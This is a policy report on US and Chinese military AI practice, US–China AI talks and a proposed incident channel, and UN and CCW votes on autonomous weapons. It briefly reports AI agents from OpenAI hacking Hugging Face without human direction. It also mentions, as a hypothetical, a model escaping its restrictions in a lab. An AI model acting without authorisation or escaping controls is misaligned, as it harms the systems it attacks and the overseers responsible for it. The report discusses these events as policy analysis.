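These orders make it harder to follow Directive 3000.09's rules on testing weapons and on approving them again after major changes. Installing a new model every few months, within 30 days of its arrival, leaves little time for testing or reapproval. The directive isn't a statute, so on a literal reading the new board could waive parts of it. Hegseth may not have intended that, and most of the models will draft reports and sort data, where mistakes do less harm. But he never mentions human judgment over the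 use of force in the public text, though the classified annexes may address it.

### Budgets for uncrewed systems

The Pentagon's current effort to buy drones in large numbers began under Biden. In August 2023 the deputy defence secretary, Kathleen Hicks, announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, mainly to offset China's advantage in numbers. It cost about $1 billion over two budget years and had reportedly delivered hundreds of systems by the deadline.

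Trump's Pentagon has asked for far more. For 2026 it requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems, most of it for aircraft. A separate programme, Drone Dominance, has about $1 billion to buy hundreds of thousands of small attack drones over roughly two years. For 2027 the department requested about $54.6 billion, up from about $226 million the year before, for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which took over Replicator's work. Congress decides how much of a request to fund, so the department may get less than it asked for.

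A large drone budget doesn't prove that weapons will choose their own targets. Pilots steer many cheap attack drones into their targets by camera, which is close human control. That control is harder to maintain with large numbers of drones. A company of soldiers with 100 drones and five pilots can fly five at a time or let software fly most of them. Jamming also encourages the use of software, because it can cut the link between pilot and drone. The department could pay for more pilots and better links, so how it divides the money will be a better guide to human control than the total.

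### Decision support in American operations

American forces have used AI to help find targets for years. Their main system, Maven, combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one map and marks possible targets for officers to examine. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Emelia Probasco reported that about 20 people in an army unit using Maven could match the work of a targeting cell of about 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison came from exercises, but if it holds in war, each person will be responsible for about a hundred times as much of the work.

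Armed forces are also using language models. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that American forces had used Anthropic's Claude in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, but it did not establish what the model had done. InternetUA noted that the United States also used AI to help plan its air campaign against Iran. In March the American commander in the Middle East, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that AI tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds and that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot.

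Cooper's statement is consistent with American policy but goes further, since the directive doesn't say "always". But he didn't say how much time or independent information officers had for each target, so it is unclear how much control they really had.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 a dispute over who limits military AI went to court. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion. On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, and gave him three days to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later the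 department ordered its removal within 180 days.

Amodei argued that the most advanced AI was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, though he accepted that such weapons might one day be important for defence. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. The department's objection was to a supplier having a say in military operations. Officials feared that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a mission it disapproved of. The company answered that it could not switch off a model running on the government's classified systems.

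The Pentagon has a good case that elected leaders, rather than a company, should set the rules for war. An officer cannot stop during an attack to check whether a contract allows it, and a company's terms can change with its management. But "lawful" is a weak limit, because no American law forbids autonomous weapons in general. The main limit is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can rewrite. If the department had no wish to do what Anthropic prohibited, accepting the clause would have made little difference for now. Officials evidently wanted to keep the option, or to establish that no supplier could take it away.

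OpenAI made an agreement with the Pentagon as Anthropic's deadline passed. OpenAI says the contract bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Since the directive requires human judgment rather than human control, it is unclear which weapons that clause would cover.

Courts have ruled once for Anthropic and once for the Pentagon. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California found that the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply chain risk was "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). Her ruling lets the Pentagon stop buying Claude but bars it from telling its contractors to cut unrelated business with Anthropic, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). On 25 September a federal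 appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon on a parallel designation under a 2018 law on procurement security. The majority found "ample support" for the view that Claude presented a risk the law covers.

In the latest reported step, Anthropic asked on 13 October for a rehearing, if necessary by the full appeals court. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth had not given the company the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The exclusion of Claude stands unless the court reverses it. Both rulings concern how far the government may go against a supplier that refuses its terms, and neither settles whether AI should select targets.

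### What open sources cannot show

No comparable dispute has become public in China. Chinese companies may not object to military use, or they may be unable to object publicly. When Reuters asked about military uses of AI, the Chinese defence ministry, DeepSeek and the weapons maker Norinco did not reply.

Outsiders do not know which Chinese weapons can attack without approval, what the PLA's rules for them are, or how often its officers overrule software. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so there are no recent operations to examine. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), a study of whether the PLA is ready for battle, draws on accounts from naval, air and army operators from the United States, India, Japan, Taiwan and elsewhere who had dealt with Chinese forces directly. They can describe how a Chinese ship manoeuvres but not what its captain sees on the screen.

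The American record is much fuller than the Chinese one, thanks to published orders, budgets, court opinions and officials who talk to reporters. But the Pentagon has not disclosed how many autonomous weapons its reviewers have approved or exempted, how often Maven is wrong, or what AI contributed to particular strikes in Iran. The imbalance between the two records can distort comparisons, because Hegseth's impatience with testing is in a public document, but a Chinese general may have given the same order in one that no foreigner will ever read.

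### Practice measured against the promises

As far as anyone can tell, Chinese practice mostly fits the position that commanders should have final authority, because most of the known purchases would inform a commander's decision. But officers have little incentive to refuse a recommendation, which weakens that authority. American practice also fits the position if Cooper's account of the Iran campaign is right, though the final decision may be brief because so few people handle so many targets.

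**Weapons under human control.** It is impossible to check whether China's own forces meet its demand that all relevant weapons be under human control. The Atlas swarm and the request for a system to direct 80 aircraft give reason to doubt it, but neither proves a breach. The United States never promised human control over every weapon, so its drone purchases are consistent with its policy. They fit less well with Parnell's assurance about human involvement and Bessent's statement that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. Agent Network would test Bessent's statement most directly if its agents began carrying out the steps of an attack as well as planning them.

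American practice conflicts most with policy on whether military AI must be reliable before it is used, because Hegseth told the department to accept imperfect alignment for the sake of speed while Directive 3000.09 still required thorough testing. China's government says it wants military AI to be safe and reliable. Its many small contracts could be a careful way to find out what works, or equally a way to get unproven software into service within six months.

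Hegseth calls military AI "a race", which describes the behaviour of both armed forces better than China's statement that it will not join an AI arms race. China's army is asking for software to find American submarines, and in July 2026 Xi called for greater military use of AI and autonomous technology.

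## Government talks between the United States and China on AI

American and Chinese officials are publicly known to have held talks on AI twice, in Geneva in May 2024 and in New York in September 2026. Their presidents have also raised the subject at six summits. The most practical result is an agreement to warn each other of AI incidents, but by early December 2026 neither government seemed to have explained how the warnings would work.

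### What talks can add to a statement

Two governments can publish the same sentence and understand it differently. In talks, officials can ask what the other side means, which they would not do in a communiqué. An American might ask whether a chatbot that criticises the Communist Party counts as a loss of control, and a Chinese official might ask which systems the Americans call "super intelligence".

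Officials can also exchange names and telephone numbers. If the software in a Chinese drone fails and the drone heads for an American ship, the ship's commanders need someone to call, which a promise of human control doesn't provide. Officials can agree in advance what an accident report should contain, such as what the system did, whether it is still running, who can stop it and what the other side should do in the meantime.

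Talks do not limit any weapon, and either government can cancel them. A government may also hold them mainly to look responsible. A fair test of a round of talks is whether a duty officer in either country can do something the next morning that they could not do before.

### Woodside and Geneva, 2023 and 2024

When Biden and Xi met at Woodside in November 2023, Biden mainly wanted to restore contact between their armed forces. China had suspended much of that contact in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. Xi complained about export controls and limits on investment. The two leaders agreed to resume military talks and begin government talks on AI, but set no date or agenda for the AI talks.

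Officials met in Geneva six months later. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American team, which included Commerce Department officials. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America, led officials from the party's foreign affairs office, the internet regulator, and the ministries and agencies responsible for science, industry and economic planning.

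The American team wanted to compare approaches to safety and raised the misuse of AI, including by China. It had said beforehand that US technology restrictions were not up for negotiation, but the Chinese team objected to them and argued that the UN should be the main forum for AI governance. Each government published its own short account, and they issued no joint statement.

In August 2024 Sullivan travelled to Beijing, where, according to China, the two sides discussed a second round of talks. That round never took place under Biden. The leaders' advisers, not the Geneva group, negotiated that November's Lima sentence on nuclear weapons. Trump then took office, and a trade war occupied most of the officials who might have resumed the talks.

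### Busan, October 2025

Trump and Xi met at an air base in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, after Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng had negotiated a trade truce. According to the Chinese account, Xi listed AI among the subjects on which the countries could cooperate, along with money laundering and infectious diseases. Trump wrote afterwards about rare earths, fentanyl and a possible sale of Alaskan oil and gas.

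The written results covered technology as a matter of trade, and neither side promised anything about AI safety. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China promised to end its retaliation against American chipmakers and its controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for electronics and weapons. The United States suspended for one year a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

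### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026 with a group that included the heads of Nvidia and Apple. The two governments discussed shared safety standards but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that chip export controls had not come up.

The visit took place amid American accusations. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) mentions a memo in which Kratsios accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies. The State Department had also sanctioned three Chinese firms over satellite images that helped Iran strike American forces.

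The leaders also discussed creating an official AI dialogue but did not formalise it. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, was optimistic, arguing that the summit had helped place AI within "a more pragmatic framework" for strategic talks. The specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were less sure what the newly announced consultation channels would achieve. Officials did not hold a session on AI until four months after the summit.

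### New York and Washington, September 2026

Bessent and He met in New York on 20 September, with Greer also present, mainly to discuss trade. Xinhua's report, published in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), covers AI in one sentence at the end. Bessent told reporters that the dialogue was now established and that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

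Four days later, China's commerce ministry said the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI, and Roytburg repeated the description in Fortune. But in 2024 China's foreign ministry had called the Geneva meeting the first of an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The commerce ministry's claim is therefore wrong about the two governments, though it makes sense if the ministry meant the first session of the new arrangement, which economic officials run, or the first under Trump. The Geneva meeting also remains the only official session known to have dealt with AI alone.

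With the change of officials, Bessent and He may repeat work that diplomats did in 2024 if they treat their talks as a new dialogue. But the Geneva officials never managed a second round, while Bessent and He had to keep meeting about tariffs. Bessent and He also have easier access to their presidents than the heads of the Geneva delegations had.

Xi then went to Washington for a state visit from 23 to 25 September. In the Chinese account of the talks, quoted by Stan, he said the countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". Roytburg reported that one of Xi's main requests was for the United States to loosen its chip controls. Trump wanted no new restrictions on AI, though according to the Chinese account he agreed that the two countries should maintain their dialogue on it.

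The two governments recorded two results on AI, a dialogue and an incident channel. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with its next exchange to take place "by November 2026". Xinhua's list of outcomes calls it the "AI Dialogue" and places the next exchange "in November 2026". The differences are small, but the officials writing an incident procedure will have to agree on one term.

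### Shenzhen and the weeks after it

In a New York speech on 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest public account of the dialogue's purpose. He wanted it to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command". These aims seem similar to Biden's policy at Geneva.

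Trump, Xi and Bessent were in Shenzhen for the Asia-Pacific summit on 18 and 19 November. Both leaders kept to their known positions on AI, and the evidence for the understanding on military decisions is still Bessent's account. The exchange promised for November may have been the leaders' conversation, since neither government seems to have published an agenda, a list of participants or results for a separate session.

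The two governments do not appear to have reached a new agreement on AI between 19 November and early December. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit near Miami in mid-December. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) counts this as their fourth meeting of the year. The trade truce extension they agreed in September lasts only two months, so tariffs could again take up most of the time. No date for another session of the AI dialogue is public.

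### How the incident channel might work

The governments have agreed to create the channel, which Bessent described as a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents, but there is no public evidence that it is operating. They have not named the offices that would send and receive warnings, defined an incident or said how quickly one must be reported. Bessent and He lead the dialogue, but a finance minister would be an unusual choice to take calls about incidents at night.

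In July 2026, about 700 AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face without human direction. If agents like these broke into a Chinese port operator's network, OpenAI would have to tell an American agency, which would pass the warning to the office that runs the channel with China. That office would alert its Chinese counterpart, which would have to find the people defending the port's network. If each of these four steps took two hours, the warning would arrive eight hours after OpenAI understood the problem. By then, the port might have shut down and Chinese officials might have concluded that the United States had attacked it.

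The company would be the first to know, so a channel between governments depends on rules requiring companies to report. In Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026), Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore pointed to the absence of the private sector. He thought the channel was well within the two governments' reach but questioned whether they would use it effectively.

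A Chinese official who received the warning would also need a reason to believe it, because a government that had attacked the port deliberately could use the same channel to call the attack an accident. A message would be more convincing if it included information the sender would normally keep secret, such as the addresses the agents were using and a way to block them. American officials might hesitate to share this information, because China could use it to learn how the agents worked.

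Governments are most likely to report incidents that the other side will discover anyway, such as an AI agent loose in a Chinese port's network. They are less likely to report a model that escaped its restrictions inside an American laboratory, or a Chinese military system that nearly fired by mistake, because the other side might not otherwise find out and the report would reveal a weakness to a rival. Officials could start with a narrow duty to report any AI system that has crossed into the other country's networks or is approaching its forces, and leave other accidents for later.

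Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University argued, in Lim and Kok's report, that the channel doesn't require the two governments to trust each other, only to recognise that both are vulnerable. He wanted designated contacts, categories of incident and emergency procedures, so that each side could establish the facts early in a crisis. The two governments have not yet announced any of these.

### Hotlines that nobody answered

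The United States and China set up a direct line between their leaders in 1998. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during the war over Kosovo, killing three Chinese journalists. The United States said the bombing was a mistake. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts, and President Bill Clinton waited a week to speak to President Jiang Zemin. After the mid-air collision of 2001, the American ambassador in Beijing spent hours trying to get senior officials to take his calls.

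The two defence ministries agreed to set up their own telephone link in 2008 and added procedures for using it in a crisis in 2015. Kurt Campbell, Biden's chief adviser on Asia, said in 2021 that the few times Americans had used a hotline to China, it had "rung in an empty room". On 4 February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call with China's defence minister. China refused, and its defence ministry later said that the United States had not created the proper atmosphere.

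The equipment worked, so upgrading it would not have helped. A Chinese officer or minister can't say much to an American until the party leadership has decided on a position, which can take days. Silence can also be deliberate, as a protest or to keep the other side uncertain. Some Chinese officials believe that hotlines encourage risky American patrols near China, much as a seat belt might encourage a driver to speed.

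China has been more willing to send notices that it prepares in advance. In September 2024 it gave the United States some warning before test-firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific. The Pentagon called the warning a good thing. But China chose the time of the test and had nothing to apologise for, whereas an AI accident would be unplanned and embarrassing.

An AI incident channel could avoid part of the hotline problem if it carried written messages instead of calls between ministers. A duty officer could acknowledge a warning without discussing it or accepting the sender's explanation. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to open centres for reducing nuclear risk, which exchange notices in standard formats. Officials could copy that arrangement for AI. Staff could send a test message every week so that they would notice a failure to answer before an emergency.

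A written incident channel would still depend on politics. China has already broken off military and nuclear talks over Taiwan. If it treats the channel as part of the AI dialogue, it may suspend both after the next arms sale to Taiwan, when the risk of misreading an accident would be higher. The two governments could reduce this danger by agreeing to keep the channel open even when the dialogue stops, though either could easily break that promise.

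Kelly and colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research organisation, argue that the American and Chinese governments need to be in the habit of talking before their first AI crisis. The record of hotlines supports this argument. Officials who have exchanged routine messages for a year are more likely to believe an alarming one.

### Risk on one agenda, access on the other

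The disagreement at Geneva has recurred in most later rounds. American officials raise concerns about dangerous or malicious uses of AI. Chinese officials usually accept that these exist, then ask why a country that wants cooperation is denying China advanced chips. The Americans regard chip controls as a non-negotiable security measure. To the Chinese, talks that exclude the controls look like a way for the leading country to discuss other countries' behaviour but not its own.

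Each side has some reason for its position. If Washington gave up chip controls in return for talks, it would lose its leverage before China had limited anything. But a Chinese official has little reason to discuss the weaknesses of Chinese models with a government that is openly trying to keep those models behind. Comparing test methods, which Bessent proposed, is also difficult because a good test for dangerous abilities can reveal how to build them.

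China's reluctance to accept the H200 suggests that offering more chips might achieve little in the AI dialogue. Stan reported that Washington approved sales of up to 75,000 chips each to about ten Chinese companies, but in September Chinese customs was still blocking the chips. Beijing seems to object more to Washington's power to decide what China can buy than to the lack of this chip.

The United States has also complained about access. On 8 September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, or training a model on the output of a better one. The agencies said the Chinese government probably knew. China called the accusation groundless. Lim and Kok wrote that the growing rivalry had threatened to derail the dialogue.

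The incident channel survived this dispute because the two sides can use it without settling their disagreement. China can complain about chips and still want to know whether an attack on a port was an accident. A shared list of reportable incidents would probably withstand it too. A joint safety standard would be harder to achieve, since China could ask for the chips it needs to meet the standard, and the United States could suspect that China wanted access to the models being tested.

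### The absence of defence officials

Neither government listed its defence ministry among the participants in Geneva, and published accounts of the New York talks name only economic officials. Others may have attended, but as far as is publicly known, the officials who run the armed forces have not taken part in the talks on AI, even though Bessent has announced an understanding about military decisions.

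Military officials meet separately. In November 2025, Hegseth and China's defence minister, Dong Jun, agreed to set up channels to keep incidents from escalating. After the Washington summit, China announced that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) called the one-page Chinese statement light on details. Xinhua mentioned the memorandum after its numbered list of eight outcomes, in a different paragraph from the AI channel, and did not connect the two.

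Because the two channels are separate, the people staffing the military link might not know what counts as an incident on the AI channel, yet officers would use the military link if an AI-guided drone strayed towards an American destroyer. If a cyber agent attacked a military network, both channels might carry messages about it, and the messages might conflict.

One argument for keeping defence officials out of the talks at first is that civilians could probably settle the first definitions faster. Chinese officers are secretive about their systems, and the defence minister ranks below the Central Military Commission's leaders, so including the ministry might slow the talks without giving them authority over the army. But civilians can't say how a navy would handle a lost drone, so any procedure for lost drones needs approval from someone who can.

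### Unofficial talks between experts

Retired officials, scholars and company scientists from the two countries have met far more often than their governments have. They can test an idea without committing anyone to it and tell officials what wording the other side might accept. The best-known of these meetings, the Brookings–Tsinghua series, preceded the Lima sentence. Sun, who wants categories for AI incidents, works at the Tsinghua centre that took part.

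Other meetings have dealt with AI in general. In March 2024, scientists including Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao met in Beijing and agreed on "red lines" for AI development. One was that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. American AI companies also met Chinese experts privately in Geneva in 2023, the Financial Times reported in January 2024. American and Chinese officials met in the same city months later.

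The red lines were more specific than anything the two governments have agreed on AI in general. They were also easier to write, because the signatories didn't have to consider the needs of an army, a customs service or arms sales, and no company or ministry had to follow them. Chinese participants in such meetings often need official permission to attend, so their views can help show what Beijing might accept. But Americans can't always tell whether they are hearing a personal opinion or a position the government is testing.

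Experts are now focusing on what officials could do next. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) covers a Brookings discussion held in October, soon after the two governments announced the new dialogue. An unofficial exercise would be a good way to test the incident channel. Former officials from both countries could play out the attack on the port, with one team sending the warning and the other deciding whether to believe it. Within an afternoon, they would learn which details the warning lacked, and could then give the governments a draft form.

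## Negotiations and votes at the United Nations and other forums

Governments have to take a public position on a text at the United Nations, whereas experts who meet privately can recommend one without committing anyone to it. Since 2023 the General Assembly, where each of the 193 members has one vote, has passed resolutions on autonomous weapons, on AI in the military domain and on AI in nuclear command. China voted for the general resolutions on military AI and abstained on those about autonomous weapons and nuclear command. The United States voted for every resolution that came up under Biden and against every one in 2025.

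### Votes and signatures since 2023

Assembly resolutions of this kind are non-binding recommendations. The First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes each autumn, and the full Assembly votes again, usually in December. The tallies below give votes for, votes against and abstentions. The last four rows are voluntary texts from outside the UN that governments can endorse.

| Text | Result | China | United States |
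|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, December 2023 | 152–4–11 | Abstained | For |
| Autonomous weapons, December 2024 | 166–3–15 | Abstained | For |
| AI in the military domain, December 2024 | 159–2–5 | For | For |
| Autonomous weapons, December 2025 | 164–6–7 | Abstained | Against |
| AI in the military domain, December 2025 | 167–5–5 | For | Against |
| AI in nuclear command, December 2025 | 118–9–44 | Abstained | Against |
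| Autonomous weapons, 2026 (committee only) | 163 for | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| The Hague summit, February 2023 | About 60 states | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | 58 states after a year | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| Seoul summit, September 2024 | About 60 states | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| A Coruña summit, February 2026 | 35 of 85 states | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

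The 2025 results come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Committee support for the resolution on autonomous weapons rose from 156 votes in 2025 to 163 in 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* and *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The 2026 total alone doesn't show how China or the United States voted.

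### The American change of vote

In 2025, the United States opposed a UN resolution on military AI that was similar to one it had supported a year earlier, as Klare (2025) noted in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. In practice, the resolution mainly arranged three days of informal talks in Geneva, with a summary by the UN's disarmament office. The American delegation said this risked "creating a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over AI.

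Three days of talks are far from centralized control, but the delegation was objecting to where they might lead. The resolutions on autonomous weapons give that worry some support. In 2023 the Assembly asked the secretary-general for a report. In 2024 it created a new UN forum to discuss these weapons, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). In 2025 it called on members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". A government that didn't want a treaty might reasonably have objected from the start, though the Biden administration had voted for the first two steps without agreeing to a treaty.

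The committee also voted separately on parts of the 2025 military AI text. According to the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025), the United States voted for an earlier paragraph that no country opposed, but against each of paragraphs 7 to 10. Russia was the only other country to vote against all four, and China voted for all four.

Some American votes that autumn had little to do with AI. The United States was the only country to vote against the annual report of the UN Disarmament Commission, which 168 states supported. According to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), the US delegate cited costs and references to gender and the UN's development goals as reasons for other votes, and asked for fewer annual resolutions. An administration with this attitude might have opposed some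 of the AI texts even if it had liked their content. On military AI, though, it gave a reason specific to the subject, which Kratsios had also given the Security Council six weeks earlier.

### China's abstentions on autonomous weapons

In 2023, China abstained on a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, alongside ten other countries, including Iran, Israel, North Korea and Türkiye, while Russia, India, Belarus and Mali voted against. Human Rights Watch (2024) noted that several abstaining countries, including China, had been investing heavily in such weapons. An abstention can't block a resolution, because the Assembly counts only votes for and against in calculating the majority. Abstaining let China avoid opposing the 152 countries that voted in favor, many of them developing countries whose support it wants, without endorsing the resolution.

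China says the CCW is the right place to discuss autonomous weapons. This could explain its abstention in 2024, when the Assembly set up a separate forum. This explanation is less convincing for 2025, when the Assembly urged the CCW to finish its work, although the same resolution also encouraged discussions elsewhere.

Another possible reason for the abstention is that China disliked the instrument the CCW was drafting. China says it supports a treaty, but only one that bans weapons with all five features on its list. The treaty the Assembly's majority wants would probably cover far more weapons. Abstaining left China free to support negotiations in principle and object to the definition later.

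### The vote on AI in nuclear command

In 2025, Mexico introduced the first General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command. In it, the Assembly demanded "human control and oversight" of the whole network used to command nuclear forces, until nuclear weapons are eliminated. This is broader than the Lima sentence, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The demand would also apply to the systems that carry an order to the crews, and arguably to software that helps a leader judge whether an attack is under way.

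None of the nine countries with nuclear weapons voted for it. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, and RSIS, a Singapore research institute, reported that China, India and Pakistan abstained.

The United States, Britain and France, three of the six opponents, made a pledge in 2022 that covers nearly as much as Mexico's text, so opposing the text does not imply wanting machines in charge. They were willing to make that promise in their own paper, but not to have the Assembly demand it. The American delegate did not mention the AI resolution in the statement on nuclear votes, and referred the committee to a joint explanation that France had given for all three countries.

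The wording on disarmament may also have put them off. The United Nations' *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the official text, opens by reaffirming that eliminating nuclear weapons is the only absolute guarantee against their use. All five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty accepted a similar sentence at that treaty's 2010 conference, so the wording is unlikely to have been the whole reason.

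Some countries without nuclear weapons also had doubts. Switzerland voted in favour but said the text did not address what makes human control of nuclear weapons different, or do enough to explain how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Egypt voted in favour but complained that Mexico had weakened the text to win over the nuclear powers, which "still elected to turn their back".

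China's abstention fits the Lima agreement better than the American vote does, because China at least did not oppose a broader version of what Xi and Biden had agreed. But Beijing could have voted in favour and embarrassed Washington without losing much. Its abstention suggests it had its own reservations about a demand covering the whole command system, at a time when it is building a faster early-warning network.

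### Votes about the sponsor

States also vote based on who wrote a text. In late November 2026 a different UN committee approved a Russian draft affirming the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military uses of AI. Few governments other than the United States object to that idea, yet the vote was only 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, and the European Union was among the critics, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Russia's deputy UN ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said the draft had won approval despite Western resistance, the state outlet RT reported.

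The tally doesn't show whether European governments disliked particular phrases or didn't want to give Russia a diplomatic success during its war in Ukraine. Similarly, the resolutions on autonomous weapons won large majorities partly because Austria, which has few enemies, introduced the first of them.

In September 2024, China declined to endorse the text of the Seoul summit on military AI, which South Korea and the Netherlands had organised with a few partners. Weeks later, it voted for the UN General Assembly's first resolution on military AI, which the same two countries had sponsored. The texts are not equivalent, since the Seoul text was longer and contained the clause on nuclear weapons, but China was clearly willing to support a text from American allies at the UN.

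### Consensus in the CCW

The CCW, which dates from 1980, contains few limits of its own. Most are in its protocols, each of which deals with one kind of weapon, such as mines or blinding lasers. There are five protocols so far, and a country can choose which to accept as long as it accepts at least two.

A new protocol would bind only the countries that accepted it, so the United States, China and Russia could let others ban autonomous weapons and stay out themselves. But the members adopt protocols, and even the mandates for negotiating them, by consensus, which means that no member formally objects. Any member can therefore block a protocol, even though it would be free not to join.

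Any member, however small, can block a text. Major powers can do so more freely because they can withstand the anger of a hundred other delegations and have allies who may support them. A government with doubts can't abstain, as it could in the General Assembly. If it doesn't object, the text goes through.

The consensus rule keeps the countries that build most autonomous weapons in the talks, which matters because a treaty would achieve little if they ignored it. Countries adopted a protocol on blinding lasers by consensus in 1995, and the United States and China both later joined it. But the rule also lets one government hold up everyone else for years, as has happened since talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014.

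### The expert group's text

A group of government experts has drafted the CCW's text on autonomous weapons. Its public working draft of May 2025 described a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other components that can select and engage a target without a person intervening in those tasks. The draft proposed banning lethal autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully and requiring "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over the rest. Commanders would have to set limits on an attack, such as the types of target, the area and the duration.

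That description is close to the Pentagon's and much broader than China's, which covers only weapons that learn by themselves and cannot be stopped. A drone that hunts radars would fit the broader description. The phrase on judgment and control combined "judgment", the American term, with "control", the term campaigners prefer.

On 5 September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a final version. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced the agreement. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called it a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The group had not yet published the text, so it was unclear how much of the 2025 draft remained. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) described the text as heavily watered down and blamed both countries. Its publisher, Lex International, favours a treaty.

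### The review conference of November 2026

The members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the experts' work. In a video message, Guterres urged them to move towards negotiating a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", as Deen (2026) reported in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, but a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted it within a year.

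Løvold describes how delegates scaled back the proposal. By Thursday evening, they had put its main parts in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. The draft now included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol". According to another sentence, the result would mainly clarify or codify existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". On Friday afternoon a new draft mentioned a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain.

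At about two on Saturday morning, delegates were considering a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". The majority had already given up the requirement that the instrument be binding. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", the phrase Guterres had used. Both had been removed by half past three, and the members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

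The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" may matter less than it seems. In 2019 the Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later its work became a treaty. The more serious losses in Geneva were the commitment to a binding result and any statement of what the instrument should forbid. Members could restore either during the next two years, but only if none of them objects.

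AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also described a softened agreement and said activists criticised Russia and the United States in particular. The evidence against Russia is more specific, since Russia reportedly made the objections on the last night. Løvold accuses the United States of helping to weaken the text earlier in the week, but does not attribute particular deletions to it. The accusation is consistent with the American vote in the Assembly. Because Russia refused to negotiate, the American delegation did not need to use a veto.

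Løvold's account does not mention China, which may have supported the majority or may have had objections and seen no need to raise them. Silence in a consensus body can be hard to interpret when another country has already objected, because a government that prefers slow progress can stay quiet while that country takes the blame.

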